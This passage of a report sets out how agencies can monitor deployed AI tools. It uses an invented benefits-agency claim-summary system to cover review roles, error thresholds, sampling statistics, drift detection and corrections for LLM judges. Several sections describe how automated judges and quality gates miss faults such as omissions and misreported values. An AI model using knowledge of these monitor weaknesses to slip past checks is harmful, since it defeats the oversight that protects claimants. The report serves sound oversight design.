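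GAO acknowledges that its framework does not set exact criteria or an acceptable level of performance, because many of these depend on the use. This is reasonable for a document that covers both fraud detection and medical imaging, but it means that an auditor can check little more than whether an agency has chosen a limit and has reasons for it.

The bigger gap is that none of the framework's questions on monitoring covers who does the work. In the part on performance, GAO does tell auditors to ask who is responsible for developing the metrics and for testing. For monitoring, auditors are supposed to interview "monitoring stakeholders", whom GAO lists as developers, quality assurance engineers, program managers and data scientists. These people can tell whether the system is running and whether its inputs have shifted, but they wouldn't necessarily know that a summary had left out the diagnosis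 that decides a claim. GAO covers roles under a separate principle, governance, so an agency that copied only the monitoring pages into a template might miss the question of who does the monitoring.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which proposes a way for outsiders to assess AI systems, includes interview questions for an organization's leaders, such as "Who is monitoring the AI system?" and "What would cause you to shut the AI system down?" A good monitoring plan would contain the answers to both.

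### "Outputs shall be subject to human review"

Organizations' AI policies and vendors' proposals include promises that a person will review the system's outputs. An article on the legal website Mondaq argues that such a statement may be accurate and still reveal very little, because people use the word "control" for three things. The stated control is the promise. The operating control is whatever puts the promise into practice, such as a reviewer who has enough time, the source documents and the power to reject an output. The evidence is the record showing that the review took place.

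If an agency has only a sentence saying that it reviews outputs, it has stated a control but has no mechanism or evidence for it. For the disability summaries, the mechanism might be an examiner who compares a sample of summaries with the claim files every morning. The evidence would be a log of which summaries the examiner read and what the examiner concluded about each one.

An agency can have records of human review without careful review, or the reverse. If caseworkers have to click "reviewed" before they can open the next claim, the agency will collect thousands of records of human review, but the time stamps may show that the average review lasted four seconds. If a conscientious examiner keeps no log, the agency can't calculate an error rate from the reviews or show an auditor that they happened.

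The sentence also doesn't specify when the review happens. As Mondaq points out, people use "human review" to mean both approval before a message goes out and a check afterwards.

Auditors made a similar distinction long before AI. GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*, which uses cost estimates as its example, describes three points at which a control can fail. The design is deficient if the control would miss its objective even when everyone followed it. Implementation is deficient if, for example, the agency has a sound policy but never tells the offices that have to apply it. Operation is deficient if people do not apply the control as designed, or if the person who applies it lacks the competence or authority to apply it effectively. A control with a deficient design cannot pass a test of its implementation or operation.

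The requirement "Outputs shall be subject to human review" fails on design, because staff could meet it by glancing at a few summaries a year, which would give no assurance that the rest were accurate. An auditor could identify this failure without opening the logs. Federal managers should find this reasoning familiar, since GAO's *The Green Book* sets the internal-control standards for their agencies. The plan needs much more detail before an auditor could test whether staff are meeting the requirement.

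### Outputs, errors and severity

A plan has to identify the outputs it covers. Otherwise reviewers are likely to check whatever is easiest to retrieve, such as the finished summaries in closed files, and may never see the ones that caseworkers discarded as useless. Some agencies may put a second AI program, a "judge", between the tool and its users to block poor outputs. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers sample the outputs such a judge rejects as well as those it accepts, because the judge's criteria may miss the harm under review.

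The plan should also state the limits of its scope. If caseworkers start using the summarizing tool to draft denial letters, that is a new use case, and reviewers cannot judge the letters by the error rates for summaries.

Reviewers then need a definition of an error. Without one, two reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same summary, and the measured error rate will depend on who is reviewing. They also need levels of severity, or a misspelled street name will count as much as a missing cancer diagnosis.

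Agencies could adapt the definitions of error severity that hospitals use. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a 290-bed hospital in Japan, classed an error as major if it affected diagnosis or management and as minor if it had no direct impact. Of the 19 hallucinations (statements that the patient's record did not support), 10 were major. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the twelve errors of context. These numbers are small, but they illustrate why a count alone can mislead, since a new version of the tool could halve the total number of hallucinations and still fabricate as often as before.

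A definition of error must also state whether additions count as errors. Several established schemes count anything not in the source as an error. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* rejected that approach for documents that explain cancer care to patients, because the added explanations make those documents useful. Its scheme has four types of error (factual, omission, noise and language) and three levels of severity. For claim summaries, an agency would probably want the stricter rule, because a caseworker could mistake an added explanation for evidence. Either rule can work if the agency chooses it before the reviews begin.

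### Ground truth, baseline and threshold

The source document can serve as ground truth for a summary. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* compared AI summaries of 100 emergency visits with the original physicians' notes, and counted inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions separately. If a plan does not specify a source to check against, reviewers may judge a summary by how well it reads. They will then miss most omissions, which can only be found by checking the source document. However, if the source document is wrong, a faithful summary of it will still pass.

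To check scores and recommendations, an agency might use the results of appeals, or ask a second official to decide a sample of cases without seeing the system's recommendation. The plan should record how long it takes to learn whether a decision was correct, so that nobody treats last month's denials as correct just because no one has appealed them yet.

A monitoring plan must specify a baseline and a threshold. Without them, staff will have to argue about each bad result after the fact, and an office with a backlog of claims has a strong incentive to keep using the system. The *AI System Implementation & Operations Plan*, a blank form from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics, has separate spaces for the baseline, the acceptable degradation and the point at which the agency retrains the model. An agency that rents its model usually can't retrain it, so it would need to write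 a different action in the last space, such as returning to an earlier version.

A threshold needs a time period as well as a number, since three serious errors in a day are more worrying than three in a year. Dolin and colleagues describe the existing monitoring of medical AI as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive". They want monitors to use statistical tests with explicit guarantees about false alarms and missed changes. An agency that picks a round number without such a test may pause a system that works well every few months, or never pause a failing one.

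### Sample, cadence and triggers

The plan should state how many outputs staff will review, how they will select them, and when they will do the reviews. Without a selection method, whoever picks the sample can pick the tidy files. Without a schedule, staff will do the reviews when the office is quiet, which may be when the system is least likely to fail.

There is no standard review interval, and NIST lists the right cadence among its open questions, but agencies can state clearly the interval they choose. Virginia ODGA tells agencies to reassess high-risk systems annually, business-critical systems "biannually" and non-critical systems every three years. The office presumably means every two years, but "biannually" literally means twice a year, which would put business-critical systems on a tighter schedule than high-risk ones. Specifying a number of days or a date would avoid this ambiguity.

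The plan should specify which events trigger an early review. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* lists updates to the model, its instructions or its tools, and changes to the record templates that the system reads. An agency should also include the arrival of a new group of users and a credible complaint. Template changes are easy to overlook. If a hospital moves the list of diagnoses to the last page of its form, a tool that handles later pages badly could start omitting diagnoses, even though nobody has changed the tool. Without a trigger, the fault will continue until the next scheduled review.

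A trigger works only if the reviewer learns of the event. The contract can require the vendor to announce updates, but providers sometimes change a model without notice, so the agency should also rerun a fixed set of old claims at regular intervals. These reruns can reveal that a known fault has returned, but they can't show how well the system handles this month's claims, which is why the same paper pairs fixed cases with human review of new ones.

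Complaints are useful for triggering a review but are a poor substitute for sampling. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) considers user complaints and serious incidents unlikely to be enough on their own for monitoring generative AI. Like the staff reports under M-26-04, complaints also tend to miss omissions. The reviewer should examine any output that draws a complaint but keep it out of the random sample, because adding known bad cases would inflate the error rate.

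### The reviewer's post, deputy and hours

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight must be set up deliberately. An organization has to designate people, train them and fit them into its structure. Otherwise, each official can reasonably assume that somebody else is checking.

Designating several people can have the same effect. The researchers tried their planning template on four uses of AI, including hiring. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers. A plan is safer if it gives the job to one post and one deputy and states when the deputy takes over.

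If the plan assigns reviews to a post rather than a named person, the duty remains when that person leaves. But the post can fall vacant, and without a deputy, reviews stop even when the postholder takes two weeks' leave.

A monitoring plan must specify the reviewer's hours, which are easy to leave out. Mondaq describes a reviewer who can technically reject an output but has to clear several hundred items by the end of the day. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. If the plan sets no hours, reviews will compete with casework, which has deadlines. Virginia ODGA provides spaces for key staff and their backups, but its table of staffing needs lists administrators, data scientists, business analysts and help-desk staff but no reviewer of outputs, so an agency could fill it in and wrongly conclude that it had everyone it needed.

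Training should cover the agency's definition of a serious error and the ways the tool usually fails. It is just as important that reviewers have access to the full claim file, so they can check more than the prose, and to the version history, so they can connect a run of errors with an update.

### From a bad result to a decision

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care built its monitoring around what staff must do when a system fails. Each plan specifies which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act when they change and what that person should do.

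The person who acts will need a record of each output, with the model version, the reviewer's verdict and the date. Without these records, the agency can't calculate an error rate or find the people whose claims a fault affected. Virginia ODGA asks agencies to set a retention period for each item they log, including any human review or override.

A monitoring plan must specify an escalation route, which sets who is told about a serious error, and a deadline for telling them. If either is missing, the finding can go unaddressed while the system keeps making the same mistake. In Australia, *Statement 38* of the government's standard for AI systems requires agencies to ensure that operators understand "when, why, and how to intervene". *Statement 37* adds a decision matrix that helps staff work out which component needs fixing, and a way to track the recommended actions. With both in place,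 an examiner would not have to improvise when something goes wrong.

The plan must also settle who can suspend the system, which is difficult even for auditors. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), which covers the office's own use of AI, commits GAO to the standards it applies to the agencies it audits. Under the strategy, two internal bodies "will consider suspending or terminating" tools that miss their thresholds for cost, schedule or performance, but as of August 2026 GAO still had to develop some of those thresholds. GAO rates its own monitoring as "developing". A committee may be good enough for research tools whose output analysts check before use. It would be too slow for a system that produces a thousand outputs a day, because a committee that meets monthly could let another 20,000 through before it considered suspension.

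Suspension can be partial. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a clinical lead suspends an AI tool only for the conditions it handles badly. The agency must also be able to work without the tool. If caseworkers have forgotten how to work without its summaries, or the agency has cut staff because of them, the official with the power to stop the tool will hesitate to do so. For this reason, Virginia ODGA includes manual backup procedures in its form. The form also asks for "system pause triggers", but it has no separate line for the person who may order the pause.

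Without regular reports, the accountable official may not see any results after launch. The Virginia ODGA form lists who receives each report and when the next one is due, which makes a missing report easy to spot.

Finally, the plan needs a date for its own revision, or it will end up describing a system the agency no longer uses. Virginia requires a revision at least once a year and after significant incidents. The revision is also a good time for the last two of GAO's practices, asking whether the agency still needs the system and whether to extend it.

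### An invented plan for 1,000 claims a day

In this invented example, a benefits agency has a tool that summarizes 1,000 claims each working day. Caseworkers read the summaries before deciding the claims. The Director of Claims is the accountable official. The agency's monitoring plan fits on one page.

| Element | Plan |
|---|---|
| Outputs covered | All summaries of new claims, including those that caseworkers discard. Letters are out of scope. |
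| Serious error | A missing, invented or wrong fact that could change whether a claimant qualifies, the amount or a deadline. All other errors are minor. |
| Ground truth | The claim file. The reviewer reads it before reading the summary. |
| Baseline | 0.1% (3 serious errors in 3,000 summaries during the pilot). |
| Threshold | Tolerated rate of 0.2%. Six serious errors in a 20-day period (1,000 reviewed summaries) require suspension. |
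| Sample and cadence | 50 summaries each working day, which a program draws at random from the previous day's output. |
| Extra review | After a change to the model, instructions, claim form or user group, the deputy reviews 50 more a day for ten days. After a complaint, the reviewer checks that summary within two days and counts it separately. |
| Reviewer | Senior Examiner, Claims Quality. Deputy: Examiner, Claims Quality. Seven hours a day free of casework, training on 100 past claims, and access to full files and the version history. |
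| Records | Claim number, summary, model version, verdict, type of error, reviewer and time. The agency keeps them until a year after the last possible appeal. |
| Escalation | The reviewer tells the caseworker about a serious error the same day, and the Director of Claims by noon the next working day. |
| Suspension | The Senior Examiner may suspend the tool at any time. The Director must do so at the threshold, and only the Director may restart it. Caseworkers then work from the files. |
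| Reporting | Every 20 working days, the reviewer sends the Director and the Chief AI Officer the number of summaries reviewed and errors found. |
| Revision | June 1, 2027, and after any suspension. |

The tolerated error rate amounts to two claims a day, or about 500 in a year of 250 working days. Caseworkers may catch some of these errors before they do harm. The Director should still know the figure before accepting the rate, because accepting it means deciding how many people the agency is prepared to expose to a serious mistake.

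At a serious error rate of 0.2%, a day's sample of 50 would contain a serious error only about one day in ten. A single error therefore doesn't show that the tool has exceeded its limit, and a day without errors is only weak evidence that it hasn't, so the plan uses a 20-day count. A tool running at exactly 0.2% would average two errors per period and reach the threshold of six in about one period in sixty, so false alarms would be rare. However, moderate deterioration could take several periods to detect. If the true rate tripled to 0.6%, the count would reach six in only slightly more than half of the periods.

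A monitoring plan should state the reviewer's hours as well as the sample size. If it takes eight minutes to read a short claim file and check the summary, 50 summaries take six hours and forty minutes, which is most of a working day. An agency that allowed two hours would be giving the examiner less than two and a half minutes per claim. Keyes and colleagues name the effort and cost of monitoring as an obstacle for health systems with limited resources, and a small benefits office would face the same difficulty. It could review fewer summaries and accept that it would take longer to detect problems.

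### The same plan without its reviewer

If the agency removed the line about the reviewer, its plan would still include a threshold and a power to suspend.

Every morning, the program draws 50 summaries and places them in a queue, but nobody opens them. Nobody compares them with the claim files, which are still available as ground truth, or applies the definition of a serious error. The software automatically logs claim numbers and model versions, but the verdict column stays empty.

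If nobody reviews the summaries, nobody records serious errors, so the count never reaches the threshold of six, however inaccurate the summaries become. If software compiles the report that the reviewer used to write, the Director may still receive a page every 20 days showing no serious errors. A Director who sees only that number may conclude that the tool has improved since the pilot. The plan offers one protection, which is that the report must also give the number of summaries reviewed. A Director who reads "0 errors, 0 reviewed" will probably ask what happened.

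Escalation also stops, because it starts with a finding. The plan requires the deputy to review extra summaries when the vendor announces an update, but the budget line that funded the deputy's post is gone. If a complaint reaches the agency's general inbox, someone will answer it, but no examiner will compare the summary with the file.

No one now holds the Senior Examiner's authority to stop the tool at any time. The Director can still suspend it, and must do so after six serious errors, but will never be told of that many. In practice, the Director would have to learn about the problem from a newspaper, a court or a persistent caseworker.

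Four lines are unaffected: the outputs covered, the definition of a serious error, the baseline and the revision date. Only the revision date requires anyone to act, and the revision could be the first time anyone notices the empty column. If the rate of serious errors had risen to 2% just after launch and the revision came a year later, about 5,000 claims would have had seriously wrong summaries by then.

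Writing "the agency will review a daily sample" in the empty line would not fix the plan, because it assigns the work to no one in particular. Mondaq makes the same point about the phrase "the organization will review". The 50 summaries would still be waiting in the queue, and no individual would be responsible for the delay.

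## How many outputs must be reviewed, and how are they chosen?

Suppose the agency has a reviewer who checks 50 of each day's 1,000 claim summaries against the files. What the agency learns depends on how rare the errors are and which 50 summaries the reviewer reads.

### The chance of seeing an error

Let p be the share of outputs with a serious error. One randomly chosen output is free of serious errors with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all free of serious errors with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one error in n reviews is therefore

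1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.2% of outputs contain a serious error, a week's 250 reviews have a 39% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 1,500 reviews, or 30 working days.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the error rate when reviewers find no errors in n outputs. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which finding no errors would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50 reviews with no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, and after 250 it could be 1.2%. An agency that tolerates 0.2% needs 1,500 reviews with no errors before it can say with 95% confidence that it is within its limit.

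During those 30 days the tool would produce 30,000 summaries, about 60 of them with serious errors. The reviewer would see about three of the 60. To catch the rest, examiners would have to check all 1,000 summaries every day. At eight minutes each, this would take 133 hours a day, or 19 people working seven hours each.

Samples are much better at revealing large, sudden faults. If an update spoils one summary in ten, the 50 summaries reviewed on the first day have a 99.5% chance of including at least one spoiled summary.

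The number of outputs reviewed matters far more than the share. Fifty random reviews give almost as much information about 100,000 outputs as about 1,000. Under a rule such as "review 5% of outputs", a small office with 40 outputs a day would review two a day and need three years to reach 1,500. All these figures also rest on the optimistic assumption that the reviewer recognizes every serious error.

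### What it costs to notice a change

Agencies usually want to know whether a system has become worse. To compare two periods, an agency first decides how often it will accept a false alarm, usually 5% of the time. It also decides how often it wants to detect a real change of a given size. Statisticians call this second figure the power of the test and usually set it at 80%. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂, each period needs about this many reviews:

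n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate in a test for changes in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. To tell an error rate of 2% from one of 4%, the agency needs about 1,140 reviews in each period. At eight minutes each, the reviews would take 152 hours per period, and the agency would still miss a doubling of the error rate one time in five.

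| Question | Reviews | Hours | Working days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a sample include an error, if the rate is 2%? (95% chance) | 149 | 20 | 3 |
| Will a sample include an error, if the rate is 0.2%? (95% chance) | 1,500 | 200 | 30 |
| Has the rate risen from 2% to 4%? | 1,140 in each period | 152 in each | 23 in each |
| Has the rate risen from 0.2% to 1%? | 1,460 in each period | 195 in each | 29 in each |
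| Has the rate risen from 0.2% to 0.4%? | 11,700 in each period | 1,560 in each | 234 in each |

Reviewing the number of outputs in the last row would take one examiner most of a year for each period. An agency with errors this rare shouldn't promise to detect when they double. It could aim to detect a fivefold rise instead, or also track minor errors, which are more common and may rise at the same time.

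Comparing one sample with a fixed limit takes fewer reviews than comparing it with another sample. About 480 reviews are enough to distinguish an error rate of 4% from a limit of 2%. The claim-summary plan makes this kind of comparison with its threshold of six errors.

Error rates from different periods can be compared fairly only if the standard for what counts as an error stays the same. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations. AI reviewers checked the same possible errors twice, confirming 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of notes with a confirmed failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A change of human examiner can shift the rate in the same way, so new examiners should re-mark some old cases before their results count.

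### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the error rate across all outputs.

A random sample can miss errors that affect a small group, because it contains few of that group's cases. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 daily claims come from people with a rare disease, and the tool makes a serious error in one in ten of their summaries, or two a day. If every other summary is sound, the overall error rate is 0.2%, so the system is within its limit even though it fails one group badly. A random sample of 50 includes about one of these claims a day, or 20 in a month. The month's sample has a 12% chance of containing none of the group's errors, and even if it contains two, reviewers may not notice that both came from the same group.

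A stratified sample fixes this by dividing the outputs into groups and drawing a set number from each. If the reviewer reads ten summaries a day from the rare-disease group and 40 from the rest, the agency has 200 reviews of the small group after a month and can expect about 20 errors. It must then weight the results by each group's real size:

overall rate = 0.02 × (rate in the small group) + 0.98 × (rate in the rest)

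Without the weights, 20 errors in 1,000 reviews would imply an overall error rate of 2%, ten times the true rate. Stratifying works only for groups the agency can identify from its records. It may know a claimant's diagnosis and language but not whether the claimant had help with the form.

In a risk-based sample, the reviewer reads the outputs most likely to be wrong or to do harm, such as summaries that cover very long files or preceded a denial. This finds more errors per hour than a random sample, but the sample's error rate is a poor estimate of the overall rate. An agency that wants to find errors efficiently and also estimate the overall rate can reserve part of the day for a random sample and report the two results separately. Alternatively, it can give risky outputs a higher but known chance of selection and weight each result by the inverse of that chance.

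Complaints are a sample that the public selects. According to Rao and colleagues, one participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Some people never complain because they don't know they can, or because it is too much work.

Appeals have the same problem, even though they come with a ruling on the right answer. Suppose an agency denies 400 claims, 40 people appeal and 12 win. The 30% success rate applies only to those who appealed. The share of all 400 denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the other 360 people had a valid claim, to 93%, if they all did. Appeals also can't reveal claims that the agency wrongly approved, because those claimants have no reason to appeal. A sudden rise in successful appeals is a good reason to examine a system, but a low number of them is weak evidence that the system works.

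### Watching for drift while the answers are late

When an AI system predicts fraud or a claimant's recovery, the right answer may not be known for months. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a 2026 study, shows that such delays can keep monitoring from detecting a decline in performance. The simulation used a mental-health classifier, a program that sorts people into categories, and an alarm that went off when its precision fell by more than 5%. When the right answers were available immediately, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With the delays of months or years that are realistic in mental health, it never went off during the simulation.

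In the meantime, the agency can monitor the inputs. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the current mix of cases with the mix at launch. It is the sum, over all categories, of (a − b) × ln(a/b), where a is the category's current share of cases and b is its share at launch. If 50% of claims at launch concerned injuries, 30% heart disease and 20% mental illness, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%, the index is 0.10 + 0 + 0.14, or 0.24. Banks often treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, but Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that such cut-offs have little theoretical basis.

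A change in inputs may not make the outputs worse. For example, the system may handle mental illness as well as it handles injuries. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a 2025 literature review, identifies this as the main drawback of methods that don't need correct answers. Testing many inputs at once also adds false alarms. If an agency tests 22 unrelated inputs, each with a 5% false alarm rate, it has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm each time it runs the tests. The mental-health simulation monitored 22 inputs, and its occasional alerts were unrelated to the actual amount of drift.

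More seriously, a system can deteriorate while its inputs stay the same. If a new law changes which injuries qualify for benefits, the files will look as they did before, but the old recommendations will be wrong. Solozobov tested input-only monitoring on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset, adding artificial drift and withholding the answers for 30 to 180 days. The monitor detected every case in which the inputs changed but none in which only the link between the inputs and the right answer changed, which no method that uses only inputs could detect. Fraudsters have an incentive to cause this kind of drift by making new frauds resemble ordinary transactions.

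Output statistics, such as how often staff overrule the system, help somewhat. Some commercial tools also estimate accuracy from the model's confidence in its answers. Solozobov warns that this confidence becomes unreliable when the link between inputs and answers changes, so the estimate tends to be too high when the agency most needs it.

Researchers are trying to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Dolin and colleagues propose two sets of before-and-after tests for medical AI, one to check whether the patients have changed and another to check whether the model performs worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that looks for disagreement between predictions and is designed not to raise an alarm when a shift does no harm. It needs no correct answers after launch, but its guarantees depend on assumptions, and its detection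 rate varied between runs. An agency that can get even a few correct answers quickly is safer relying on a small sample reviewed by people.

### What control charts add

A control chart helps staff decide whether today's figure is unusual. It has a center line at the normal level and a limit three standard deviations to either side. For a share p̄ among n outputs, the limits are

p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

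Suppose 12% of the 1,000 daily summaries normally report that the file lacks a recent medical examination. Staff would investigate a day outside the limits of 8.9% and 15.1%, so they would look into a day at 16% but not one at 13.5%. Eight days in a row above 12% would also deserve attention, since a run that long on the same side of 12% happens by chance less than 1% of the time. Real claims vary by weekday and season, so the agency may need to widen the limits based on its own past data.

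This chart works badly for serious errors, because most days' samples of 50 contain none. A cumulative sum chart suits rare events better. Each day, the reviewer adds the number of errors found to a running total and subtracts a small allowance, such as 0.18, but never lets the total fall below zero. Three errors on alternate days in one week raise the total to about 2, while three errors spaced two weeks apart never raise it above 0.82. The agency chooses the total that triggers an alarm. A lower trigger gives earlier warnings but more false ones.

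If the agency runs an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Newer methods limit the total risk of a false alarm however often staff check. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines such a method with a few correct answers and many machine-made answers. The monitor calculates a cautious lower estimate of the current error level and raises an alarm only if that estimate exceeds the original level by more than the agency tolerates.

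### Correcting the verdicts of an automated judge

A second AI model acting as a judge can read all 1,000 summaries every day. But it makes mistakes too, so the share of outputs it flags is not the error rate.

The correction needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. If the true error rate is p, the judge flags p × sensitivity of the outputs correctly and (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) wrongly. Adding these and solving for p gives

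p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges in the same way. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 6% of the summaries. The true rate is

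(0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77 ≈ 3.9%

Of 1,000 summaries, about 39 are bad. The judge flags 31 of them and misses eight, and it also flags 29 good ones.

The agency has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs that humans have checked, and those estimates are uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used the correction for a model that decided whether points from different reviewers were similar. The model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With only three mistakes among the 94, the true specificity could plausibly be from about 91% to 99%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their final intervals, but they had to assume that the model made mistakes equally often on pairs of human reviews, which they hadn't tested.

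In some cases an agency would get a more precise error rate by ignoring the judge and using only the human-checked sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. Suppose the agency estimates sensitivity and specificity from 200 randomly chosen summaries that humans have checked, then runs the judge on 20,000 more. By the formula, the corrected rate is 3.9% plus or minus about 3.4 percentage points. If the agency just counted the errors humans found in the 200 summaries, the margin would be about 2.7 points. The paper also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and human labels alone gave a more precise result than any of the judges with correction. On an easier benchmark, a judge with correction was more precise than human labels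 alone.

The correction is almost useless when errors are rare. At a true error rate of 0.2%, the same judge would flag about 32 summaries a day, of which only one or two would be bad. If the agency believed the specificity was 0.972 instead of 0.970, it would calculate an error rate of 0.46%, more than twice the true rate. With 0.968, it would get a negative rate. To know the specificity to within 0.2 percentage points, it would need people to review about 28,000 good summaries.

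A judge's accuracy can also change when the system it judges changes. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of bad outputs changes, as long as the judge treats good and bad outputs as it did before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found cases where that condition failed badly. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well a judge separates good outputs from bad. When one judge marked biology answers, this figure was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. An agency should therefore measure its judge's accuracy again whenever the vendor replaces the underlying model.

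Fiedler had better results with a method that starts from the error rate humans find in a sample and uses the judge only to adjust that estimate. Suppose humans find errors in 4% of a sample, and the judge flags 5% of that sample but 6% of all outputs. The sample probably has slightly fewer errors than outputs overall, so the agency raises its estimate by some fraction of the one-point difference. It uses the fraction that makes the estimate most precise, which is close to zero when the judge is poor.

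### How reliable the judges are

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted one error in each of 416 records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system, then had six LLM judges look for the errors. The two best judges caught 85% and 89% of the errors and wrongly flagged 3% and 5% of the correct records. These rates are close to those of the hypothetical judge above and create the same problem. If 1% of records contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be real. All six judges were open-weight models much weaker than the best available in late 2026, so a current judge might do better.

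The judges needed the evidence as well as the output. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not tell good records from bad ones. Even with the full record, they had the most trouble with values the agent had misreported, and a majority of judges caught only 35% of these. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge pointed out that the value contradicted the record but passed it anyway.

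Omissions are even harder for LLM judges to detect, which matters for a tool that summarizes medical evidence. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their audit of AI scribes. They removed, added or altered one fact in each of a set of clinical notes, then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the original, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not make the judges usable for detecting omissions.

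Having the judge model list the facts in the consultation and then check the note for each one helped it find omissions. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of good notes. A cheaper version caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The correction formula divides by about 0.22 for the first version and 0.31 for the second, so any error in the flagged rate becomes three to five times as large in the corrected rate. An agency could use the lists to help its examiners, but it shouldn't rely on these judges to measure omissions.

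Adding judges helps less than it seems because they tend to make the same mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise concludes that majority voting is not a general remedy, and reports that one of the stronger judges it tested changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped.

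A judge can also detect a fault without the system acting on it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's food-ordering chatbot on computer-generated conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated quality gate passed all of them, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. By the rule of three, the gate would catch at most about 13% of such defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate again passed all 220. Its developers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed checks, not to the judge's scores. No formula could have corrected the result, because a flagged rate of zero contains no information about how many defects the gate missed.

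### Using the judge to choose what people read

Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to combine automated and human review. One good answer is to treat the judge's verdicts as groups in a stratified sample. In the earlier example, the judge flags 60 of 1,000 summaries and passes 940. The examiner could read 25 from each group every day and calculate

overall rate = 0.06 × (rate among flagged) + 0.94 × (rate among passed)

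With that judge, about half of the flagged summaries and fewer than 1% of the passed ones would be bad. The examiner would find about 13 bad summaries a day, compared with two in a random sample of 50. The estimate of the overall rate of bad summaries would be about as precise as one from 110 random reviews.

This approach doesn't require the agency to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity. If the judge overlooks an omission, the summary goes into the passed group, where the examiner may still find the error. A worse judge would make the examiner's time less productive, but it wouldn't bias the estimate, because a person checks a random sample from both groups every day.

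## Who can do the reviewing?

Every sampling method above needs a reviewer who can recognize a wrong summary and has no reason to overlook it. The benefits agency could assign the reviewing to the caseworkers who use the summaries, the claims program that owns the tool, a quality unit outside that program, its central AI office, the vendor, or an outside auditor.

### Six candidates for the job

The table compares them for the disability summaries.

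| Reviewer | Can see | Knowledge of claims | Independence | Cost | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker who uses the output | Own cases only, with the file, before the decision | High | Low, since the tool speeds up the caseworker's own work | No new post, but 133 staff hours a day if every summary gets a full check | Can reject one summary |
| Claims program office | All summaries and files, plus staff corrections and complaints | High | Low, since it answers for the backlog | One examiner for 50 summaries a day | Usually, at the price of slower casework |
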